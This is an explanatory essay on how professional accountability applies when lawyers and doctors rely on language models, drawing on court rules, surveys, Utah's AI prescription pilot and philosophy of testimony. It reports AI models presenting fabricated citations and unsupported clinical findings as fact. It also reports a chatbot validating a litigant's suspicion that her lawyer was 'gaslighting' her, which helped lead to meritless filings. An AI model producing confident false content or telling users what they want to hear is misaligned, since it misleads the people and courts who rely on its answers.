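# Professional accountability when lawyers, doctors and other experts rely on language models

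## What does a professional answer for when signing a piece of work?

Professional accountability means that licensed practitioners, such as lawyers and doctors, must answer personally for the work they do under their licence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many practitioners have done part of that work with language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. A model cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so a person, usually the one who signs, is responsible for whatever it contributes to a court paper or medical record.

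Signing is routine. A lawyer in an employment dispute finishes a brief that cites a dozen earlier decisions, signs it electronically and files it. A doctor who has just seen a patient with a cough opens the visit note, reads through it and clicks a button to sign.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a lawyer's signature means in US federal courts. Under the text quoted in Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), at least one attorney must sign every pleading, motion and other paper in their own name, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. A lawyer who presents a paper also certifies its contents to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 sanctions* lists four things the lawyer certifies: they have no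 improper purpose, the legal contentions have a basis in law, evidence supports the factual contentions, and any denials fit the evidence. The basis in law can be existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* uses the same wording for the state's courts. A decision that no court ever gave is not existing law. The lawyer makes these assertions to the judge, and the other side spends money answering them.

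An honest mistake is not always a defence. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied an older version of the rule, under which signers also certified that they had read the paper. A publisher of trade directories had accused a competitor of copying false entries that the publisher had planted as traps. The trial court made some telephone calls and found that nine of the ten supposedly false entries were accurate. The justices upheld a sanction (a court's penalty for conduct in a case before it) against the publisher, which had signed some of the papers itself, because a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the mistake. Under the current rule, a lawyer also certifies a paper by "later advocating" it, so a lawyer who defends a brief at a hearing vouches for it again.

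No single text defines what a doctor's signature on a clinical note means. Federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require the person who provided or evaluated a service to authenticate the entry about it, and hospitals, insurers and licensing boards add their own requirements. In practice, a doctor who signs asserts that the visit took place, that the findings are real and that the assessment and plan are the doctor's own. Other clinicians act on those assertions. If the note records clear lungs, for example, the next doctor will assume that somebody listened to the chest. The patient may also read the note, and an insurer pays based on it.

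### Four ways to hold a professional to account

When the assertion turns out to be false, four kinds of consequence can follow. Different people start them and have to prove different things.

| | Who starts it | What they must show | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The opposing party, or the judge without being asked | The lawyer filed without reasonable inquiry or for an improper purpose | A fine, the opponent's legal fees, a public reprimand |
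| Professional discipline | A licensing body, often after a complaint from a client, patient, judge or colleague | A breach of professional rules, or unfitness to practise | A reprimand, conditions on practice, suspension, loss of the licence |
| Negligence suit | The client, the patient or the patient's family | A duty, work below the standard of care, and a loss that this work caused | Damages, which an insurer usually pays, and dearer insurance later |
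| Employer or insurer action | A law firm, hospital, liability insurer or health insurer | Whatever the contract, by-laws or policy require | A job, the right to treat patients at a hospital, insurance cover, repayment of fees |

Sanctions are the quickest of the four, since the judge already has the document and both sides before the court. Florida Justice notes that a court may impose only what is enough to deter a repeat, and that an opponent must serve a motion for sanctions 21 days before filing it, which gives the lawyer time to withdraw the document. A judge who acts without a motion need not wait, but must first order the lawyer to explain. The signer's firm normally shares responsibility for the breach.

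Professional discipline concerns the right to practise. A licensing body can act even when nobody has suffered a loss, because it exists to protect future clients and patients. Most American states require clear and convincing evidence to discipline a lawyer, while English tribunals decide on the balance of probabilities.

A negligence suit, by contrast, fails without a loss, however careless the work was. The court judges the work against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done, and the claimant usually needs another member of the profession to testify to that standard. Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. A client who sues over a bad brief generally has to show that a good one would have won, so the court must in effect try the original case as part of the negligence suit. Similarly, a patient has to show that the illness would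 have taken a better course with competent care.

Action by employers and insurers is the least visible of the four, but it can still end a career. When an American hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, it must report the restriction to a federal data bank, which other hospitals have to consult before they let the doctor practise. A health insurer can demand its money back if the clinical note does not support the service billed.

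A lawyer can face all four over one false statement. A doctor who signs a false note normally faces only the last three, because the note goes into the patient's record and the doctor certifies nothing to a court. Opposing lawyers usually search clinical notes for mistakes only after somebody has sued over an injury or the treatment. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two professions' records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI fabricated, over 800 of them about licensed lawyers. Nobody keeps a comparable tally of clinical notes.

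### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a source

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers set its billions of internal numbers by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting them to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. To write a reply, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete.

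The loop in which a language model predicts each next word has no step that looks up a fact, unless a developer adds one. For a famous decision, which appears many times in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually the correct citation. An obscure point of state employment law may appear rarely or never. Yet legal citations nearly all have the same form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page and a year. The model can fill in each part plausibly, and the resulting citation may not refer to any real case. It can just as easily complete a medical reference, with its surnames, journal and year. Training can add to the problem. If graders give credit for right answers and none for admitting ignorance, a model that always answers will score better than one that sometimes declines.

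False content that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. In legal work it takes two main forms, which need different remedies. A fabricated authority is a case, statute, quotation or study that does not exist. A misrepresented authority is a real source that the writer cites for something it does not say.

Developers reduce the first kind by connecting the model to a database. The software turns the user's question into a search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so the model writes its answer from text that contains the real citation. Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the CourtListener archive of court opinions, offers such a connection to several popular AI assistants. In Hicks's words, the assistant then "looks up real cases instead of guessing". The search may still miss the decision that matters, and the model may misdescribe a passage it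 was given or add a citation from its training that was not in the results.

Hicks sorts the mistakes by what it takes to catch them, and a database helps least with the subtler ones. A lookup tool can catch a citation to a case that does not exist; Free Law Project's tool for developers checks citations against more than 18 million in its archive. To find out that a later court has overturned a real case, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. A lawyer has to read a real case carefully to see that it does not support the argument, and has to know the client and the dispute to see that an argument harms the client. In tests by Harvey, a company that builds legal AI, even the strongest models sometimes made this last kind of mistake, conceding points that the client had no need to give up or dropping strong arguments from earlier filings.

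Software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit also has a real source to work from, but it can still add findings that the recording doesn't support. Most notes of a visit for a cough describe a chest examination, so a sentence about clear lungs is a likely continuation whether or not the doctor used a stethoscope.

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process and in the same competent style. A junior colleague who was unsure would often leave a gap or a query in the margin. A model can also express doubt, but the absence of doubt is weak evidence that its answer is right. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Most had encountered hallucinations, including invented references, and several described fluent, plausible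 answers as persuasive in themselves. The trainees most often checked answers against guidelines and established references, but they also said that spotting an error depended on what they already knew. The researchers recruited this small group from one region and from people willing to talk about AI. The point about prior knowledge still holds, because a reader who cannot detect an error from the prose needs another source to correct it.

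### How many lawyers and doctors use models, and for what

Surveys from 2026 put AI use among American lawyers at roughly 60% to 80%. Much of the variation comes from who ran each survey and which lawyers they asked. The State Bar of Texas, in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), reported 62%, up from 30% two years before. Its figure is the most useful of the group because it has no software to sell, although its announcement covers one state and doesn't give the number of respondents. Legal publishers, which sell AI tools, reported higher use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) surveyed 506 attorneys between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 70% of those at law firms used AI at least weekly. The share who used it three or more times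 a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year.

Legal research is among the top uses in these surveys and is the task in which a hallucination does the most damage. In Texas, 53% of users named it, or about a third of all respondents. ChatGPT was the most common tool there, with 63% of users, compared with 30% for the leading product built for lawyers. Other lawyers use language models to draft letters, summarise documents or prepare court filings. The firm lawyers in the Law360 survey worried most about wrong answers, then about malpractice claims.

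For doctors, the fullest survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Its headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% named at least one use of their own, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the association lengthened its list of uses over that period and some of them don't require a language model. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, which are the kinds of document that a doctor signs. Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis.

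Use has kept growing since. In November, Doximity, a professional network that offers AI tools to its members, published a survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Use was lower in Britain in an earlier poll by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which found that 28% of over 2,100 general practitioners used AI at work (Clinical Services Journal, *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*).

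Usage records show doctors using AI for clinical decisions more than survey answers suggest, since surveys depend on what people recall and admit. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of 270 million queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, above all treatment and management. Doctors probably describe some of this use in surveys as summarising research. Clinicians also often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they have less of the prior knowledge that the German trainees relied on to notice mistakes.

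Much of this use happens where employers cannot see it. The trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed mostly used free applications on their own devices. A survey of 1,300 legal professionals by 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, found that 69% used general-purpose AI for work but only 46% of firms had adopted it. Another 43% figure from the survey is the share who said their firm had no AI policy and planned none. An employer who does not know that a model was used is unlikely to step in before the client or patient finds the error.

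### What the rules take for granted

Few lawyers or doctors dispute that the professional is responsible for the work. The D.C. Bar, the association for lawyers in Washington, tells its members that they must review and verify the final output however they did the work. Fourteen of the 17 German trainees said that the decision stays with the doctor, and British doctors said much the same in interviews for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. The consequences of that responsibility are still unsettled. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability frameworks first.

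Under Rule 11, a lawyer's signature certifies a belief formed after an inquiry. Readers of a clinical note similarly assume that the doctor examined the patient before reaching a view. Neither profession ever required the signer to write every word. Partners sign briefs that associates drafted, and senior doctors countersign trainees' notes. But it used to be hard to produce a competent draft unless somebody had read the cases or seen the patient, so the draft was some evidence that a person had done the work. A language model can produce such a draft even if nobody has read the cases or seen the patient.

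Whether a signature keeps its old meaning depends on what the signer does with the model's output. Verification means checking the output against a source other than the model, such as the cited case, the patient or the record. Deference means adopting it as one's own professional judgement without independent grounds. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they mean to check it, so deference is not always laziness. A lawyer can file the same signed brief after reading all twelve decisions it cites or none of them, and if the citations are sound, the judge and the client are unlikely to learn whether the lawyer read them.

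## Why do professions control certain work, and does a language model take that control away?

Even a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it has the right to speak for someone else in court, which no software has. State law likewise allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe. Occupations were fighting over rights like these long before language models existed, and the best-known account of those fights is *The System of Professions* (1988), by the American sociologist Andrew Abbott.

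Earlier sociologists mostly defined professions by a list of traits, an approach that *Medicine as an ideal-type profession* traces to Talcott Parsons. Abbott looked at the work instead. His central term, jurisdiction, means an occupation's recognised claim to do a kind of work. Occupations make that claim in law, before the public and in the workplace, and the results can differ. A hospital's rules may let only doctors choose a drug, while in practice an experienced nurse on the night shift tells the new doctor what to order. Professions also form a system in which one usually gains work only when another loses it or gives it up.

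Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, professionals sort a person's problem into their profession's own categories, and in treatment they act on it. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the link isn't obvious, and it matters most to his theory. If every diagnosis leads to a set treatment, other people can learn the routine and take over the work, but if the reasoning is so obscure that nobody can tell good work from bad, outsiders stop trusting it. Abstract knowledge helps a profession keep control of its work because people who know the theory can explain why the routine works, handle the cases where it fails and claim new problems.

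When two occupations want the same work, Abbott found that the contest can end in several ways.

| Settlement | Who does what | Example among people | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation does the work and owns the theory | Surgeons operating | A company's model treats patients with no clinician |
| Subordination | One occupation directs, another carries out parts of the work | Nurses under doctors, clerks under lawyers | The model drafts, and a lawyer checks and signs |
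| Division of labour | Each occupation takes a separate part | Architects and engineers | The model takes routine cases, doctors take the rest |
| Intellectual control | One occupation keeps the theory and lets others practise | Psychiatrists and other psychotherapists | Doctors write the guidelines and audit the results |
| Advisory control | One occupation comments on work that another controls | Chaplains counselling a doctor's patients | The model suggests options and the doctor decides |
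| Division by client | Occupations do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists for richer patients, social workers for poorer ones | People who cannot afford a lawyer use a chatbot |

The professions' rivals for control of this work are the companies that build and sell language models, because those companies lay claim to it. A language model is not an occupation and cannot make such a claim itself.

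### A dismissal claim and a repeat prescription

Suppose a warehouse worker is fired three weeks after complaining about unpaid overtime and asks a lawyer whether it is worth suing. The lawyer's diagnosis is that the firing may be retaliation, a separate wrong from the unpaid wages. Inference takes longer, because the lawyer has to work out from earlier decisions whether a three-week gap suggests that the complaint led to the firing, and whether the court is likely to believe an employer who blames the worker's lateness. Treatment could be a demand letter, a lawsuit or advice to drop the matter.

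Given a typed account of the facts, a language model can attempt all three by naming the claim, arguing from cases and drafting the complaint. But it works only from what somebody typed, and the worker may not have thought to mention a written warning from the month before. Drawing out such facts is part of the diagnosis and stays with the lawyer, as do signing the complaint and appearing in court. Either the lawyer or the model may do the inference. A lawyer who reads the cases and rebuilds the argument has used the model as a subordinate. If the lawyer only checks that the draft reads well, the model has supplied the inference, even though the law still gives the lawyer full control of the work.

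The medical example is the renewal of repeat prescriptions, which Utah has let Doctronic automate. Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, and it began the pilot in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* calls the pilot the first in the country to authorise autonomous renewals by AI. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

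Under the agreement, patients prove who they are and upload a photograph of the pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. Patients then answer questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. These steps belong to diagnosis, applying clinical guidelines to the answers is inference, and sending the renewal to a pharmacy is treatment. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Its list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

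The doctor's role in the pilot shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In Abbott's terms, the pilot starts as subordination and would end as a division of labour, with doctors keeping some intellectual control through the monthly audits. The pilot has moved slowly. In November, ten months after the launch, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request.

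Prescription renewals were an easy target for automation because doctors had already made them routine. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Utah's AI office made a similar comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), weighing the value of a full health record against the information clinicians usually have when they renew.

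The state's Medical Licensing Board disagreed that renewals are routine. In April it recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. In effect, the board was saying that the task still involves inference. At a conference that Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gave the example of a patient whose laboratory results may mean that the doctor should change the dose or stop the drug.

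The board also objected to how the state had decided. Its head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members learned of the pilot from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that five AI specialists oversee it, none of them a doctor. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI office cannot waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the field agrees. The state's licensing division, which is that agency here, did agree, but the doctors on the board had no say. In *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, an official told Fierce Healthcare that the commerce department is "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time". In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to the doctors' review in the first phase and promised to involve the board more.

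Utah has since gone beyond renewals to first prescriptions, which require a diagnosis that no doctor has yet made. In October, WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that the state had authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year programme for mild to moderate acne, though its headline describes the system as working without direct human oversight.

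### Assistant or replacement?

A language model can be seen as the professional's newest subordinate. Lawyers have long handed work to clerks and doctors to nurses, while doing the main reasoning themselves and answering for the result. Several rules treat AI the same way. In Texas, according to an American Medical Association (AMA) summary of state laws, practitioners who use AI must stay within the scope of their licence and review every record created with it. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that the AMA has also published a framework under which individual tasks will change but doctors remain central. Professions have often kept their standing this way, by handing off tasks while keeping control of the underlying theory.

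The comparison with clerks works less well when the signer cannot redo the reasoning. A partner normally knows the field better than the clerk does, whereas clinicians who ask OpenEvidence about specialties outside their own are relying on it for expertise they lack.

Subordinates can also gain control over work. Nurse practitioners began under doctors' supervision and now prescribe independently in many states. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, cites them as a precedent for AI. But nurse practitioners took on responsibility for prescribing along with the work, because each holds a personal licence and can lose it.

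Another view is that the model already does the inference and the profession keeps only the liability. This describes a lawyer who signs an argument they could not have made, or a doctor who approves renewals that software has reasoned out. Utah's agreement removes part of that liability too. The licensing division promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic accepts full responsibility for monitoring the system. If the pilot reaches its later phases, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who did not do the reasoning and does not risk professional discipline for it.

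Legally, the model is still subordinate to the professional almost everywhere. In the workplace, the inference passes to the model whenever the professional who signs stops redoing it, and outsiders can rarely see that happen. Abbott expected such gaps between law and practice because legal rules about who controls work change more slowly than working habits.

### What the public gets in return for the monopoly

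A professional licence is a bargain in which the state forbids most other people to do the work, and the holder accepts examination, discipline and personal liability in return. Some economists doubt that the public gains enough from this arrangement. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that American doctors had used licensing to limit their numbers and raise their incomes, and he wanted to abolish it.

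The Cicero Institute makes a related case for AI, arguing in its bill that oversight should protect public health rather than "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". The bill would create a new kind of licensed provider, a company that delivers care through AI. Some of these systems could diagnose and prescribe with no human involved in each case. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. Any rule restricting what the AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of a nine-seat board, with clinicians holding four of the seats. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, and neither passed.

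Defenders of licensing reply that patients and clients need protection that a market cannot provide. *Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) places the professions where private contracts and government regulation both systematically fail. Patients usually cannot judge a treatment beforehand, and often cannot judge it afterwards, so a contract offers them little protection. A regulator cannot sit in on every consultation. The professional therefore needs a personal reason to do the work well, such as the threat of losing a licence.

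This is a good defence of answerability, but it does not justify every restriction a profession asks for. A resolution proposed within the AMA called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Doctors would gain from such a ban whether or not it made patients safer. The same suspicion of self-interest applies to the other side. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) observes that the Cicero bill's cap on damages, its two-thirds rule and its insurance mandates plainly serve AI companies.

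The harder problem for the bill is what the company would give in return. A state can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but Nonalgorithmic notes that software makes the decision about the patient, while the bill shields the only doctor involved, a medical director, from automatic professional liability for what the software does. The AMA's own October framework also uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", and expressly not as a licence to practise medicine. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* compares human licensing with a possible equivalent for AI, in which developers would repeat competence tests every year and hospitals could switch off a model that fell below a threshold. Such checks might control quality better than complaints to a medical board do, but they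 would not give an injured patient a person who can explain the decision.

### Can a chatbot practise without a licence?

Laws against unlicensed practice enforce the monopoly. They have always had to separate advice about one person's problem, which needs a licence, from general information, which anyone may publish. Software had already blurred that line by 1999, when a federal judge in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced legal documents from a customer's answers. Within months the state legislature exempted such programs, as long as the seller clearly stated that they were no substitute for a lawyer.

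The insurer Nippon Life brought a similar claim against OpenAI on March 4, 2026, in the federal court for northern Illinois (AI Law Wiki, *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License*, 2026). By Nippon's account, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against it and wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer reminded her that the settlement was final. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and the reply was yes. She fired her lawyers and filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help. The Daily Journal reports that after the judge refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT for 44 more filings in a second lawsuit, including one that cited a case Nippon says does not exist.

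If this account is right, ChatGPT supplied the diagnosis, the inference and the treatment. Dela Torre represented herself, so she alone answered to the court for the filings, though she was the person least able to check them. Nippon concedes in its complaint, as quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*, that ChatGPT can pass a bar examination, but points out that no state has admitted it to practise. In Abbott's terms, the examination tests abstract knowledge. To be admitted, a person must also take an oath, and a court can later disbar them.

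Nippon wants $10.3 million in damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the fault lay in the design, because OpenAI built a system that does not refuse to move from giving legal information to giving legal advice. On that view, more accurate citations would not have fixed the problem. Nippon's claim is awkward because the laws exist mainly to protect clients from bad advisers, and Nippon is the client's opponent. An order as broad as the one Nippon seeks would also take help away from people who have no lawyer.

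Legislators have tried both broad and narrow rules. A New York bill would bar chatbot operators from giving "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and would let people sue over it, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). It exempts developers that only license the underlying technology to others. California's AB 489, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, covers only how an AI tool presents itself. Companies that develop or deploy the tool may not let it use terms such as "M.D.", or other wording that falsely implies a clinician's licence, but a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor could still give the same advice. PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare*, written before the measure became law, describes it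 as an extension of laws against deceptive claims by human practitioners.

### Patients and litigants who go straight to the model

Many people already use chatbots in place of professionals, without waiting for legislators to act. Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026) reports a British poll of more than 2,000 people in which 15% had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing their general practitioner. A quarter of these chatbot users blamed long waiting lists, so the title's "preferring" is too strong for some of them. About a fifth of the chatbot users, or roughly 3% of everyone polled, decided against seeing a professional because of something the chatbot told them. The poll cannot show how many of them needed care. Graham Lord, who led the study, described the result as "an unregulated AI healthcare system alongside the NHS".

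Unmet need is at least as great in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For most of those problems, a chatbot takes no work from lawyers, because no lawyer was going to do it. This is closest to Abbott's division by client, and it gives the least supervised advice to people who can least afford to correct a mistake.

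People also seem to value more in a human adviser than the quality of the advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes an experiment that showed participants replies to 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies as more helpful and more empathetic than the columnists', but said they would rather take their own problems to a person. Bertina and Shakeri argue that a chatbot makes its users feel understood, although nobody is clearly answerable for what it tells them. Someone harmed by its advice can try to sue the company, but has no licensing board to complain to.

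## Can an expert rely on a language model as on a colleague?

Like other chatbot users, lawyers and doctors who consult a language model get an answer that no licensed professional has vouched for. Yet they already take much of what they believe from other people. A surgeon operates on the basis of a pathologist's report, and a trial lawyer accepts a tax specialist's opinion without working through the tax code. Whether they can rely on a model in the same way depends on what makes it reasonable to trust these colleagues.

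### Why experts depend on one another

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody could work as an expert without such trust. His main example is a 1983 physics paper about short-lived particles, which had 99 authors. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent another 60. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

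In Hardwig's account of this kind of trust, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, such as A's training and the inquiry A has carried out. They are not evidence for the claim itself, which is no better supported after B hears of it than before. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads about a heart complaint and diagnoses it themselves will usually do worse than one who listens to a cardiologist. But Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence.

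The pathologist's report passes that test because somebody looked at the slide. It is much harder to say where the chain behind a model's answer ends, and when the model has fabricated an authority, there is nobody at the end of the chain. The chains may also get longer when AI systems get their information from other AI systems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardwig's argument to such systems.

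### When is somebody's word enough?

Hardwig's formula doesn't specify how much B has to know about A. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, by which they mean any statement, in or out of court, from which someone else forms a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps.

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on testimony. Some look for reasons to trust people in general, others for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics find both versions too demanding. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Small children could hardly learn anything from their parents if they first needed such reasons.

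Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Critics say this permits gullibility. In one of their examples, someone finds a notebook that aliens dropped. It seems to be in English, and it reports that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but would be foolish to believe it.

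A language model resembles the notebook more than the stranger. Reid thought that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth, and a model's fluent English does not show that it shares this disposition. Anyone who has heard of hallucination also has a reason to doubt a model, at least on the kinds of claim that models often get wrong. Both camps would therefore expect a professional to have positive reasons to think the model reliable on the type of question at hand.

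On the assurance view, someone who tells you something gives you a reason to believe it by taking responsibility for its truth. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, defends this view and distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, similarly separates influencing a person's evidence from inviting their trust. If a doctor sees a colleague put on a mask before entering a patient's room, the doctor has evidence that the patient is infectious. If the colleague says so, the doctor also has the colleague's assurance, and can hold the colleague responsible if it was false. On this view, a model can provide evidence but cannot give that assurance.

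### What kind of source is a model?

If a model's output is not testimony, it might be more like an instrument reading. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses a laboratory test for lead. A machine gives a reading, a database stores it, and a clinician states that the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. Only the clinician asserts anything. The reading still deserves trust, because technicians check the machine against known standards and a faulty result is likely to show up later. A language model working from text alone could write the same sentence because numbers like that are common in lab reports. The sentence would mean the same and might be true, but the sample would not have influenced it.

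The output might instead be other people's testimony, passed on secondhand. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably transmit information that people justified earlier, but have no justification of their own. Reynolds adds that the training text reflects past corrections. For example, if doctors gave up a treatment years ago, most of the text a model's developer collected will reflect that. But a model whose training is over won't have information about a drug recalled this morning unless somebody connects it to a current source.

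Hila's description fits settled matters, such as the usual dose of a common antibiotic, which thousands of authors have written down and corrected, but it fits new problems less well. When a model produces an argument that the warehouse worker's dismissal was retaliation, no earlier author has made that claim about that worker. The lawyer has to assess the argument itself, and it makes little difference who or what produced it.

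Whether a language model is more like an instrument or a source of testimony depends on the question and on what the model is connected to. A model that runs its own code and reads the error messages is closer to an instrument, because it can use the results to correct its errors. A model that retrieves and quotes a court's opinion passes on testimony that the lawyer can trace. A model that answers from training alone usually gives the professional neither a calibration record nor a named author to go back to.

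### Can a model assert anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can perform speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as promising and asserting. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites work on both sides, including some suggesting that models could make assertions but not perform other speech acts.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives a six-step argument against relying on a language model as on a colleague. He uses "assertion" narrowly, to mean speech in which people pass on knowledge by giving their word.

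1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to take the listener's purpose in the conversation properly into account and to speak accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
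6. So present models cannot make assertions.

The first step comes from Paul Grice, who saw conversation as a joint activity in which each party contributes what the shared purpose requires. The argument depends mostly on the second step, that a chatbot has no discursive respect for you, which Almotahari defends indirectly. In a joint activity, respect calls for respect in return. If you walk away while somebody is in mid-sentence, you owe them an explanation, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is still writing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it some in return, so the fact that you owe it none implies that it has none for you.

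This inference has a gap. Almotahari accepts that an adult can speak respectfully to a small child who owes nothing in return, because the adult carries most of the conversation. A critic could compare the chatbot's user to that child. Almotahari would presumably answer that such exchanges are not cooperative conversations in Grice's sense. That answer protects his conclusion but makes it depend more heavily on his narrow definition. He also argues more briefly that developers train models to produce plausible text without regard to its truth. That describes only the first stage of training, since developers can later reward correct answers.

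Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, make the best case for counting a computer's words as an assertion. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words. The message has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari replies that the employee's announcement works through cooperation and the computer's does not. But he excludes employees who read out a script mechanically, and passengers still find the right gate from the many airport announcements that are made that way.

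Freiman and Miller are right that people can gain knowledge from speech without respect behind it. But in their example of an airport announcement, the airport or airline is responsible for what is said, whoever or whatever voices it. Often no organization is responsible for a chatbot's answer in this way, and developers of general-purpose chatbots usually tell users to check important answers themselves.

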